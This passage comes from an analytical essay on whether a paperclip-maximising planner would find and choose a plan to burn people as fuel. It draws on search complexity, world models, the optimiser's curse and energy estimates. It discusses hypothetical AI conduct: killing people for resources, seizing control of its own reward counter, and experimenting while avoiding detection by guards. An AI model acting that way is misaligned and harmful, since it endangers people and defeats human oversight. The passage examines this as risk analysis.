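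Experts haven't been able to turn such lines into advice. Haworth (2013), in *Chess Endgame Records*, calls these extreme lines "the greatest challenge to explain in chess terms". People have also struggled to predict their length. The longest forced mates for three, four, five, six and seven pieces take 28, 43, 127, 262 and 549 moves. From this trend, Haworth estimated a 90% chance that some eight-piece position would need at least 1,000. ChessBase reports that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky later searched the eight-piece endings without pawns and found that the longest win took 584 moves. His figure counts moves until mate or a decisive change of material, and the seven-piece record by that count was 517, so the comparison with Haworth's estimate is inexact. Endings with pawns could also contain longer wins. But the growth was much smaller than people had expected, and they learned this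 only by searching.

The tablebases are good evidence that a simple objective and a complete search can produce a plan hundreds of steps long that nobody designed. They are weaker evidence that a machine making paperclips would find such a plan, because a chess program starts with the exact rules of its world, and those rules fit on a page. The programmers had also already listed every move in the 549-move win as legal, just as the mill's author had listed burning. The tablebases don't show whether a machine could acquire an equally reliable model of factories, fuel and people.

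### AIXI, the general form of the argument

The most general version of the argument doesn't require anyone to write down the rules of the world. It is based on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent takes actions in turns and, after each one, receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards up to some final turn.

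AIXI doesn't know how its world works, so it treats the world as an unknown computer program. It considers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received, given the actions it has taken. It gives shorter programs, which are simpler explanations of the past, much more weight than longer ones. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.

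AIXI calculates the expected total reward for each available action. It averages over the programs according to their weights and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later turn, given what it has seen by then. It takes the action with the highest expected total, observes what happens, drops the programs that predicted something else, and repeats the calculation.

AIXI is the mill program with its hand-written rules replaced by every possible set of rules. Nobody has to tell it that bodies contain energy. If its observations support sets of rules in which they do, those rules will affect its choices.

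The averaging can also make a maximiser act on weak evidence. Suppose the mill program assigns probability *p* to the rules above, under which burning a worker yields fuel, and 1 − *p* to a version in which it yields none. The plan of making twice, burning and making twice more is then expected to make 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 4*p* clips, while the best harmless plan makes six. The program would burn a worker for any *p* above zero, however small, because it has no other use for those three steps. If coal were certain to be available, the harmless plan would make 12 clips, and no value of *p* would make burning a worker the better plan.

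AIXI is an awkward model for a paperclip machine because it maximises the reward it receives, whatever produces that reward. If people set the reward by counting paperclips, AIXI might do better by taking control of the counting than by making paperclips. That would be a form of wireheading, which Dmytry gave as a reason to doubt the paperclip story. AIXI would behave like a paperclip maximiser only if the reward matched the number of paperclips no matter what AIXI did.

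No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its calculation covers infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them would ever finish. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version with limits on time and program length, which a computer could run in principle but only with an enormous amount of computation.

### What the argument proves

The finite-search argument proves that, under three conditions, a maximiser can output a plan even if the plan appears nowhere in its objective and its designer never thought of it.

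The number of possible actions and the number of steps must both be finite. Otherwise, there may be no best plan to output. If the mill could wait indefinitely while its stock of wire grew by a coil a day, waiting a day longer would improve any plan, and the search would never end. This condition is easy to meet, because a digital machine can send only a finite number of different signals in a finite time.

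The guarantee also requires a complete search. If the mill program checked only 24 of its 243 plans, chosen at random, it would have about a one in ten chance of checking the best one, but about an 84% chance of checking at least one of the 17 plans that beat six clips. It would then output a plan that burns somebody. An incomplete search can therefore miss the best plan and still find a harmful one, if harmful plans that score well are common. In the mill they make up 7% of the plan space, but they could be far rarer among plans with hundreds of steps and thousands of possible actions.

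Finally, the system ranks plans by the outcomes its world model predicts, which may differ from what happens when it acts. The 549-move checkmate is perfect by the rules that the tablebase uses, which leave out the fifty-move rule. In a tournament, Black could claim a draw hundreds of moves before losing the rook. Similarly, if the remaining workers would run away as soon as the mill burned the first one, but the model left this out, the program would still output the same plan, and the mill would make six clips.

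## How much searching a long plan takes

A machine that checks every plan in a finite plan space would eventually reach the human-fuel plan, as defenders of the paperclip story say, but "eventually" could mean any length of time. Checking the mill's 243 plans takes an instant, while checking every possible message that fits on a phone screen would take longer than the age of the universe.

The message "Running late, the train is stuck outside Coventry." has 50 characters. At the usual eight bits per character, that is 400 bits, so there are 2^400 possible messages of that size, or about 2.6 × 10^120.

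In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the matter in the observable universe could have performed no more than about 10^120 elementary operations in its whole history. He based this on a theorem in quantum mechanics that limits how many operations a physical system can perform per second, given its energy. He also estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers people had built performed about 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote.

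So a computer made of everything in the universe, running since the big bang, would not have finished listing the 50-character messages, let alone predicting what each would lead to. Quantum computers could in principle search an unsorted list in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, but that only raises the limit from 50 characters to 100.

Hay's stamp collector has to consider every sequence of bits it could send in a year. A line that carries a million bits per second can send about 3 × 10^13 bits in that time, so the number of possible sequences has about 9.5 trillion digits. Lloyd's 10^120 operations are also the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history accurately, so if the device's model of the universe were fully detailed, scoring one sequence would take all 10^120. A rougher model would need far fewer operations, but the device would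 still have as many sequences to check, and its year would end before it had sent anything.

### Keeping the guarantee without the list

The number of plans for the paperclip mill grows in the same way, tripling with each extra step and exceeding 10^120 at 252 steps. A program doesn't need to list them all, because the best way to continue depends only on how many workers, how much fuel and how many steps remain. The mill can have only 24 combinations of workers and fuel. The program can find the best action for each combination at each step by working backwards from the last step, as programmers do for endgame tablebases. For 252 steps, it applies the mill's rules 18,144 times (24 combinations × 3 actions × 252 steps) and finds a plan as good as any other.

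A huge number of plans therefore doesn't by itself make the best one hard to find. The method works for the mill because the mill has few possible states. A factory described by 400 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular door is locked or a particular machine is running, could have as many states as there are 50-character messages.

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) asked whether any general method could avoid this growth. STRIPS is a language for describing planning problems. It represents a state as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action, and postconditions, which the action makes true or false. For example, "burn a worker" might require that the worker is present and the furnace is lit. It would make "fuel is available" true and "the worker is present" false.

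Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the length of the problem's description. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. All known methods for solving such problems can take exponentially longer as the description grows. Most computer scientists believe no method avoids this in every case, but nobody has proved it.

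Planning is hard partly because even the shortest plan can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, 20 discs take at least 1,048,575 moves, and each further disc roughly doubles the number. A computer can still decide whether a plan exists without storing one. It picks a possible halfway state, checks whether one plan leads from the start to that state and another from there to the goal, and splits each half in the same way. This saves memory, but the computer may have to try every possible halfway state.

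Simplifying the actions may not help much. Bylander showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. It becomes much easier if each action changes only one fact and requires only that certain facts be true. A slightly modified version of the block-stacking puzzle meets that condition, but burning a worker for fuel doesn't, because it changes two facts.

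AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, also needs a huge amount of computation because it is so general. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, it considers programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for up to *t* steps every turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate, using only programs proven never to overestimate. A turn takes time of order *t* × 2^*l*. Even a one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits, and 2^8,000 is about 10^2,408. Hutter calls the factor 2^*l* "unreasonably large" and likens the approach to typing monkeys, one of whom eventually writes Shakespeare. Before the first turn, AIXItl also has to check a list of possible proofs, which typically takes far longer than any reasonable number of turns.

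These results don't show that a particular planner would miss a particular plan. Bylander studied methods that must succeed on every problem, and set aside rules of thumb that solve most problems efficiently. Many planning problems are much easier than the worst case. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, by Lipovetzky and Geffner, introduced a measure called width, which is roughly how many facts a planner must track together. Their search takes time that grows exponentially with the width rather than with the size of the whole problem. In many of the field's standard test domains, the width is small when the goal is a single fact, so even a search that doesn't estimate its distance from the goal can solve these problems quickly.

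### Cutting a plan into pieces

Planners usually make a long plan manageable by dividing it into pieces. If a planner has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans. At a billion checks per second, checking them all would take about 3,200 years. Suppose instead that the plan consists of four independent five-step pieces, and the planner can detect when each one is complete. Each piece has 10^5 possibilities, so the planner needs at most 4 × 10^5 checks, which take less than a thousandth of a second.

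Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, proved a general version of this result. Their algorithm divides its effort among searches that start from different points it has already reached, and gives more to the points that look promising. If an ordinary guided search takes time *T*, theirs can at best take time proportional to *q* times the *q*-th root of *T*, where *q* is the number of useful starting points. If *T* is 10^20 and *q* is 4, this gives the same 4 × 10^5.

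The search can still be much shorter when almost all the clues are misleading. They describe a search with two options at each of 100 steps and a single solution, which gives 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, complete paths. There are 1,000 clues halfway down, of which one lies on the way to the solution and 999 are misleading. A simple method finds all the clues and then searches below each of them. It visits at most about 2.3 × 10^18 positions, over 500 billion times fewer than there are paths. But they also proved that if any of the clues might be the right one, no algorithm can avoid work that grows in proportion to the number of clues.

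Some plans can't be searched one block at a time without risking a worse result. Suppose the mill's programmer splits its five steps into a block of three and a block of two, and has the program pick the best plan for each block in turn. This takes 27 + 9 = 36 checks instead of 243. Five plans tie for best in the first block, with six clips each, and four of them leave the mill with three workers and no fuel. If the program picks one of those four, it can then do no better than burn a worker and make two more clips, for a total of eight. The fifth plan burns a worker at the end of the first block and allows a total of ten, but searching the first block alone can't identify it as better because the benefit appears only in the second. Dividing the plan badly can therefore reduce the total by two clips, and the program still burns a worker.

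In other problems, progress on one subgoal undoes progress on another. Korf (1985) gives the example of the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, where every known method has to disturb parts of the cube it has already solved. A planner that refused to undo a completed subgoal would get stuck. Plans for a whole economy would often be like this, since the steel that goes into a power station can't also become paperclips.

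Someone or something also has to suggest where to divide the plan. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) describes a program that learns its subgoals from the positions it explores while trying to solve problems, including those it fails to solve. Earlier methods in this family learned only from complete solutions. Learning from failures as well reduced the amount of searching the program needed to become good at a task. A designer therefore doesn't have to write the intermediate steps of a plan, although the program needs many problems to practise on.

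### What a good guess is worth

A planner can also save effort by making better guesses about each step. If it draws complete plans at random from a proposal distribution that gives a certain plan probability *p*, it will need 1/*p* tries on average to draw that plan. If only one choice is right at each step, *p* is the product of the probabilities of the right choices. With a one in two chance of choosing correctly at each of 20 steps, *p* is 1 in 2^20, so the planner will need about a million tries on average.

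| Chance of the right choice at each step | Average tries for 20 steps | Average tries for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10^20 | 10^100 |
| 1 in 2 | about 1 million | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 9 in 10 | about 8 | about 38,000 |
| 99 in 100 | about 1.2 | about 2.7 |

The top row describes a planner that has ten options at each step and no information about which to choose. Moderately good guesses make a 20-step plan easy to find but leave a 100-step plan out of reach. Length matters much less once the guesses are very good, which is why small improvements in the guesses can suddenly make long plans feasible to find.

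Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proved that a planner can do about as well without relying on luck. Their Levin tree search always extends the partial plan with the lowest ratio of length to probability. It considers at most *d*/*p* partial plans before reaching a solution of length *d* and probability *p*, or about 21 million for the 20-step plan with even odds at each step. The ratio includes length because a search that always extended the most probable partial plan could follow an endless series of likely steps and never return to a slightly less likely branch that contains the solution.

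They also analysed random sampling, where the probabilities of all the successful plans add up. This matters for the plan to use people as fuel, which could have many versions with different furnaces, factories or orders of events. If a guide gave each of a thousand versions a probability of one in a billion, a planner would need about a million tries to find one. If the guide gave them all a probability of zero, the planner would never propose any of them.

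To test the idea, the researchers used a neural network to guide searches on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The guided searches were competitive with a leading general-purpose planner. In Sokoban, though, a program can check whether it has solved the level. A paperclip maximiser can't check whether its plan is the best, because there might be a better one it hasn't found. It can only keep the best plan so far and decide when to stop looking.

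### How AlphaZero learned what to try

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows how a system can learn to make good guesses from little more than an objective. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no advice about strategy, and it began by playing at random.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program uses these to explore continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to promising positions so far, or have not been tried often. After many explorations, it chooses a move based on how often it explored each one. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to how often the search explored each move, and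 its estimates closer to the actual result.

The search improves on the network's guesses, the network learns from the improvement, and the next search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, though it trained on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

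AlphaZero learned from practice games which moves were worth considering, so a designer doesn't have to write the guide either. But AlphaZero could lose any number of these games without harm, and a factory system could practise that way only inside an accurate model of its world.

Learned guidance can also misdirect a search. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the network's probabilities during training so that the program would sometimes explore moves it otherwise neglected. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis point out that searches like AlphaZero's spend most of their time beneath the first high-reward position they find. If that reward is misleading, the time needed to recover can grow as an exponential of an exponential in the depth of the solution. A factory planner that found a profitable coal contract early might spend all its time refining coal contracts and never consider other sources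 of fuel.

### Language models as planners

AlphaZero needed separate training for each game. A planner that might come up with a plan to use people as fuel would need guesses that work across chemistry, transport, finance and many other fields. Large language models are the most obvious source of such guesses. Until recently, researchers had good reason to think these models planned poorly, because a series of studies had found that they could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks.

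Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that this was no longer true. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and Sokoban, and wrote them in a standard planning language. The language models could not use other software, and a separate program checked every plan they produced. For comparison, the researchers gave conventional planners 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. One of these planners was Scorpion Maidu, which won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

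They then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so a model could no longer tell a truck from a package by its label. The renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
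| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the models did worse with random names, so part of their guidance came from knowing what the words meant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped much less than the others'. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so some of its success may have come from similar problems in its training. But it never recognised the other four domains, and it solved only seven fewer tasks in them with random names.

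Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. The models used general strategies, such as putting all the blocks on the table and building the required stacks from there. They cannot have found these plans by listing alternatives. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write at most 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning on a task. If each step took ten tokens, that would be enough to write out a 200-step plan about 32 times, but with just two options per step there would be 2^200 such plans.

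A plan of this kind can be very long without being very ingenious, and the language models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The test also accepted any plan that reached the goal. Conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, and a maximiser's task is more like that, since it must find the plan that makes the most paperclips. Language models also use far more computing power and are not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists. But within a few model generations they have gone from solving none of these tasks to rivalling specialised planners, so an argument that relies on their inability to plan is out of date.

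### "Get more energy" as a shortcut

Instrumental subgoals make long plans easier to find because they are useful for many objectives. A planner that has made steel, delivered parcels and run a bakery will have learned that more energy usually helps, so when it starts planning how to make paperclips, it can try getting more energy early in its search. Securing a power supply would often both get past a bottleneck and solve a subtask, and Orseau and colleagues suggest that a search could treat either as a clue that it is on the right path.

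The planner can also store a useful sequence of actions and reuse it as a single action, which Korf called a macro-operator. Suppose a planner with ten basic actions has stored five routines of five steps each, including one for securing a power supply. If four of these routines make up a 20-step plan, the planner can find it by checking at most 15^4 = 50,625 combinations instead of 10^20. A larger library increases the number of combinations, but even 1,000 routines would give only about a trillion, far fewer than 10^20.

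However, "get more energy" leads to coal, gas, sunlight and uranium as well as to people. A guide trained on how industry obtains energy would suggest power stations long before it suggested people. Suppose it proposes looking for energy one time in five, then proposes people as the source one time in 100,000, and has an even chance of getting each of the plan's ten remaining steps right. The planner would need about 512 million tries on average to propose the human-fuel plan. If it could score 80,000 plans per second, the rate at which AlphaZero examined positions, this would take under two hours. If its model of the economy took a second to score each plan, it would take 16 years. If the guide proposed people only one time in ten billion, even the faster planner would need about 20 years.

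These figures are invented, but the search time changes from hours to decades while the objective, the available actions and the plan stay the same. So showing that an exhaustive search would find a plan isn't enough to show that a machine somebody could build would find it. Real planners look at only a tiny part of their plan space, and whatever guides the search determines which part. The sceptics are right that something must point a real maximiser towards burning people, but that could be training rather than a designer, and it need only make the idea likely enough to come up in the time available.

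## What the planner must know about the world

When a search finds a plan to use people as fuel, the planner still has to score it with its world model. If the model is wrong about something the plan relies on, the plan may work badly in practice, however thorough the search was.

A missing fact can rule out a plan almost as well as a missing action. Deleting the burning action from the paperclip mill made the plan impossible. Suppose the programmer instead keeps the action but forgets the line that adds fuel, so that burning a worker only removes the worker. The best total falls from ten clips to six, and 58 of the 243 plans reach it. Burning a worker no longer raises the total, but doing so in a spare step after the fuel has run out doesn't lower it either, and 32 of those 58 plans do this. In a real factory, burning a worker would take some effort, and even a tiny penalty for effort would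 break the tie in favour of plans that burn nobody.

### The knowledge behind the human-fuel plan

The text used to train a system on a large share of the world's writing will include the facts about body fat and furnaces that the plan needs. But the system also has to connect these facts to making paperclips. For example, it might have to relate the energy in a gram of fat, as given in a chemistry book, to a model of a factory that tracks monthly electricity bills. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists moving between models at different levels of detail among the unsolved problems in the theory of agents.

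Predicting how people would respond is much harder. They might run away, cut the power or call the army, depending on what they expected the machine to do next. A model that learned from factory records would have no examples of people responding to being used as fuel. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) mentions a similar problem in economics, the Lucas critique: a policy based on a model of people's behaviour can fail because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

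The model must also represent which of the system's own actions could start the chain. Suppose a program can only send purchase orders. Even with a complete model of furnaces, it would still need to predict that a particular order to a particular firm would get a furnace installed without anyone asking what it was for. No textbook contains this, so the program would have to learn it from its own records or by trial and error.

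### Why nobody could build Hay's model

The model in Hay's stamp collector has to predict every packet that comes in. People write many of those packets, so the model must predict what everyone who receives the device's messages will write back. Their replies may depend on whom they talk to first and what else they read that day.

The device also chooses a whole year of packets in advance. If a stamp dealer answers an offer with a question the model didn't predict, the device's later messages will no longer fit the conversation. If the model had a 99% chance of predicting each reply correctly, a plan that needed 1,000 correct predictions in a row would have about one chance in 23,000 of getting them. A system that somebody could build would revise its plan after each reply, so it wouldn't need to predict the whole year exactly, but it would still have to predict people well enough to choose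 the next message.

Faster computers wouldn't fully solve this. Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. A complete model would have to include Emmy herself, along with her model.

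Hay's device and AIXI are both in Alexei's position. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state precisely how AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its world, and to prove that a variant of AIXI fails in these ways.

The world is harder to predict when the people in it can anticipate what the planner will do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of an unfinished road, whose builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. No map of that road can be accurate. People who suspected a machine of planning to burn them would likewise have good reason to act against its predictions.

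A planner can still use a rough model. A driver can plan a route to a new city without planning every turn of the steering wheel, and the human-fuel plan doesn't require a model of every atom in the furnace. But a planner with a rough model loses exhaustive search's guarantee of finding the best plan, because the plan with the highest predicted score may not be the best.

### The optimiser's curse

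The model is also likely to overrate the top-ranked plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when any process ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the highest, the chosen option will tend to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

This is true because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

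Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. All the options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85*s* with three options and by 1.54*s* with ten.

The chance that one such error exceeds *x* standard deviations is roughly e^(−*x*²/2). Among *N* errors, about *N* × e^(−*x*²/2) should be that large, and this number falls to one when *x* = √(2 ln *N*). When *N* is large, the largest error is therefore near *s* × √(2 ln *N*), or about 5*s* for a million plans.

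This matters most when the model's estimates are more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose a factory planner has 1,000 ordinary plans, each truly worth 100 units of output, and its estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 2. It also has 1,000 exotic plans, each truly worth 70, and its errors for these have a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest estimate is about 106 among the ordinary plans and about 102 among the exotic ones, so the planner usually picks an ordinary plan and gets 100 units.

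Now a faster computer lets the planner check a million exotic plans, a thousand times as many as before, with the same model. The best-looking one scores about 119, and the planner almost always picks it and gets 70, which is worse than its result from the smaller search.

A machine's ignorance can make a bad plan rank highest, though sceptics sometimes treat it as a protection. If the model overestimated how much energy a body yields, the system might choose to use people as fuel. The plan would then kill people even though it produced less energy than the model predicted.

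In practice, the curse is usually milder than in these examples. Smith and Winkler note that it shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. Thousands of versions of the human-fuel plan would share one estimate of the energy in a body, so there would be far fewer than thousands of independent chances for a lucky error.

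A planner can correct for the curse by combining each estimate with its prior expectations, discounting surprising scores more heavily the less reliable its estimates are. If the factory planner knew that exotic plans are all worth about 70, it would dismiss the score of 119 as an error. Smith and Winkler showed that this correction removes the predictable disappointment. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that it requires trustworthy prior expectations and is often infeasible to calculate. They also doubt that prior expectations can account for a proposal's flaws when a search chose the proposal because it looked good by those same expectations.

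### An agent that beat its own model of Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to predict what would happen next in a level of the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by staying alive. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model.

The controller found a way of moving that prevented the monsters in the model from shooting. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the shorter version of the work, describes how the controller could even make a fireball disappear as it began to form. No movement has that effect in the real game. The controller had found an error that the model made in situations unlike those in its training data.

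The size of the failure depended on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model. At a very low setting, the model's monsters never shot, whatever the controller did. Controllers trained at that setting scored a perfect 2,100 in the model most of the time, but did worse in the real game than random moves, which averaged 210. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, though too much made the model too difficult to learn from.

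The controller was a trained policy that didn't plan ahead, but planners have the same problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two standard planning methods on publicly released world models and measured how often the search ended in a plan that scored well under the model but failed. These failures couldn't be detected using the models themselves. Limiting the size of the actions eliminated only some of the failing plans.

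Designers can also make a planner pessimistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a method from 2020 that treats a step as a dead end if the model's predictions about it are very uncertain. A factory planner built this way would probably avoid burning people, because it would have no data on the results. That protection would weaken as the model improved.

### What success at long tasks implies

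So far, the sceptics have a good case that a planner could easily know too little, but that case becomes harder to make as systems succeed at longer and more varied tasks. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubted that AI would develop malevolent intent, proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of it. Many trained systems have no separate part that predicts the world. But Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must still contain predictions of the world.

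The theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. So if δ is 0.1, the agent does at least 90% as well as a perfect one. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Anyone who can see what the agent does when given different goals can then work out *P* with an error of at most

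√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With δ = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals with 101 subgoals, and at most about 0.7 points for goals with 10,001.

In the proof, an observer learns about the world from the agent's choices. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a furnace lights when somebody presses the switch. The agent meets its goal if it presses a left-hand button and the furnace then lights at most 60 times in 100 attempts, or if it presses a right-hand button and the furnace then lights more than 60 times. The agent can't affect how often the furnace lights, so a competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. The observer repeats this with other thresholds. If the agent changes buttons at a threshold of around 70, the furnace lights about 70% of the time, and the agent's policy must already have contained that information.

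The theorem makes strong assumptions. The world must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to observe all of it and get from any state to any other. Even the mill breaks the last assumption, because no action brings back a burned worker. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. It also reduces the range of goals the agent must be able to achieve.

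Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's requirement. The method still recovered the world's rules with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem makes it hard to imagine a system that can achieve almost any long series of goals in the world without knowing how the world works. We can conclude much less from it about a specialist. A system that is good only at making paperclips may fail at every goal that would reveal what it knows about burning bodies, and it may know nothing about them. Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. Even a general agent can be badly wrong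 about rare events. If an action has a particular result one time in 1,000, the first theorem's bound for 101 subgoals allows an error almost five times that probability. The first theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses the information in its policy to plan.

Sceptics can also use this result. If general competence requires an accurate model, then training a generally competent agent is at least as hard as learning that model. Richens and colleagues conclude that when it isn't feasible to learn how a domain works in advance, an agent will have to learn some of it by acting.

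### Repairing a model by experiment

A planner that doubts its model can run experiments, but they take time. To estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of five percentage points, it needs about 100 trials, and halving the error takes 400. It might run 100 trials of a furnace setting in a day, but it can't run 100 trials of how a government responds to a massacre, and the first massacre would change how the government responds to later ones.

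Experiments can also expose the planner. It could learn much about the energy in bodies from published research or by burning animal fat, without alarming anyone. But to learn whether guards would notice a missing worker, it would have to risk detection. If each trial had a 1% chance of attracting attention, the planner would have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials unnoticed, and less than a 2% chance of getting through 400. Once people noticed, they would change their behaviour, and much of what the planner had learned about them would be out of date.

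## Whether using people as fuel would be the best plan

A planner could think of burning people, predict the results correctly and still not do it, because some other plan would make more paperclips. In the mill, putting coal on sale was enough to push burning a worker down to fourth place. The real world has plenty of coal, so the rank of burning people depends on how much energy their bodies hold and what it would take to get it out.

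### The energy in eight billion people

The most useful figures come from an archaeological study, *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* (Cole, 2017), which examined whether prehistoric people ate one another mainly for food. Using published chemical analyses of four men, Cole added up the calories from fat and protein in each part of the body and got 143,771 kilocalories for a 66-kilogram man. About 126,000 of these come from the parts that people have usually eaten, but a furnace would burn the other parts too.

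Most people are smaller than Cole's men, and many are children. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) uses an average weight of 50 kilograms across adults and children. Scaling Cole's total down to that weight gives about 109,000 kilocalories, or 456 million joules, per person. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^18 joules, or 3.8 exajoules.

Burning every living person would release about 3.8 exajoules. The world uses roughly 600 exajoules of primary energy a year, so this would meet demand for a little over two days. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put the sunlight reaching Earth at about 1.75 × 10^17 watts, which delivers the same amount of energy every 22 seconds.

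These inputs are rough because four men are a small sample and dietary calories slightly understate the heat from burning protein. Even if the true total were twice as large, it would equal less than five days of energy use and less than a minute of sunlight.

The usable amount is smaller. About two-thirds of a body is water, and boiling it off would take nearly a fifth of the heat. If a power station turned 35% of the remainder into electricity, an average body would yield about 36 kilowatt-hours. The machine would also have to use energy to find, catch and transport each person. If a robot drawing one kilowatt spent more than 36 hours on each person, the plan would use more energy than it produced.

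People would do what they could to slow down a plan to use them as fuel. Cole points out that people are much harder to hunt than small game because they can fight back, run away and think of ways to escape. He also found that a person holds far fewer calories than a mammoth, a horse or a red deer. He took this poor return as a sign that prehistoric cannibalism often had social or cultural motives.

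The machine couldn't repeat the plan either. Cole puts a modern man's needs at 2,400 kilocalories a day, so a man's body holds about as much energy as he eats in 60 days. Raising another man to burn would take many years of food, and the machine would get far more energy by burning that food instead.

### Coal, cattle and iron

The carbon in a fuel is a rough guide to its energy. The figures below for living things come from Bar-On and colleagues, and those for coal and oil come from Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). The coal figure includes undiscovered deposits.

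| Source | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10,000 to 20,000 | at least 160,000 times as much |
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 times |
| Oil | 100 to 300 | at least 1,600 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | nearly twice |
| People | 0.06 | |

Much of that coal may never be worth mining, but one per cent of it would still hold over 1,600 times as much carbon as everyone alive. Coal is also easy to get. An average body holds about as much heat as 18 kilograms of coal, which would cost less than two dollars at $100 a tonne. A factory program that can order wire can also order coal, and can do so without provoking a military response. Even if a machine could burn only animals, it would do better to start with cattle than with people.

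Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else." For a paperclip maker, the most useful of these atoms are iron. A person contains about three grams of iron, enough for perhaps three paperclips. All the people alive contain about 25,000 tonnes, and the world's steelworks produce that much steel in roughly seven minutes.

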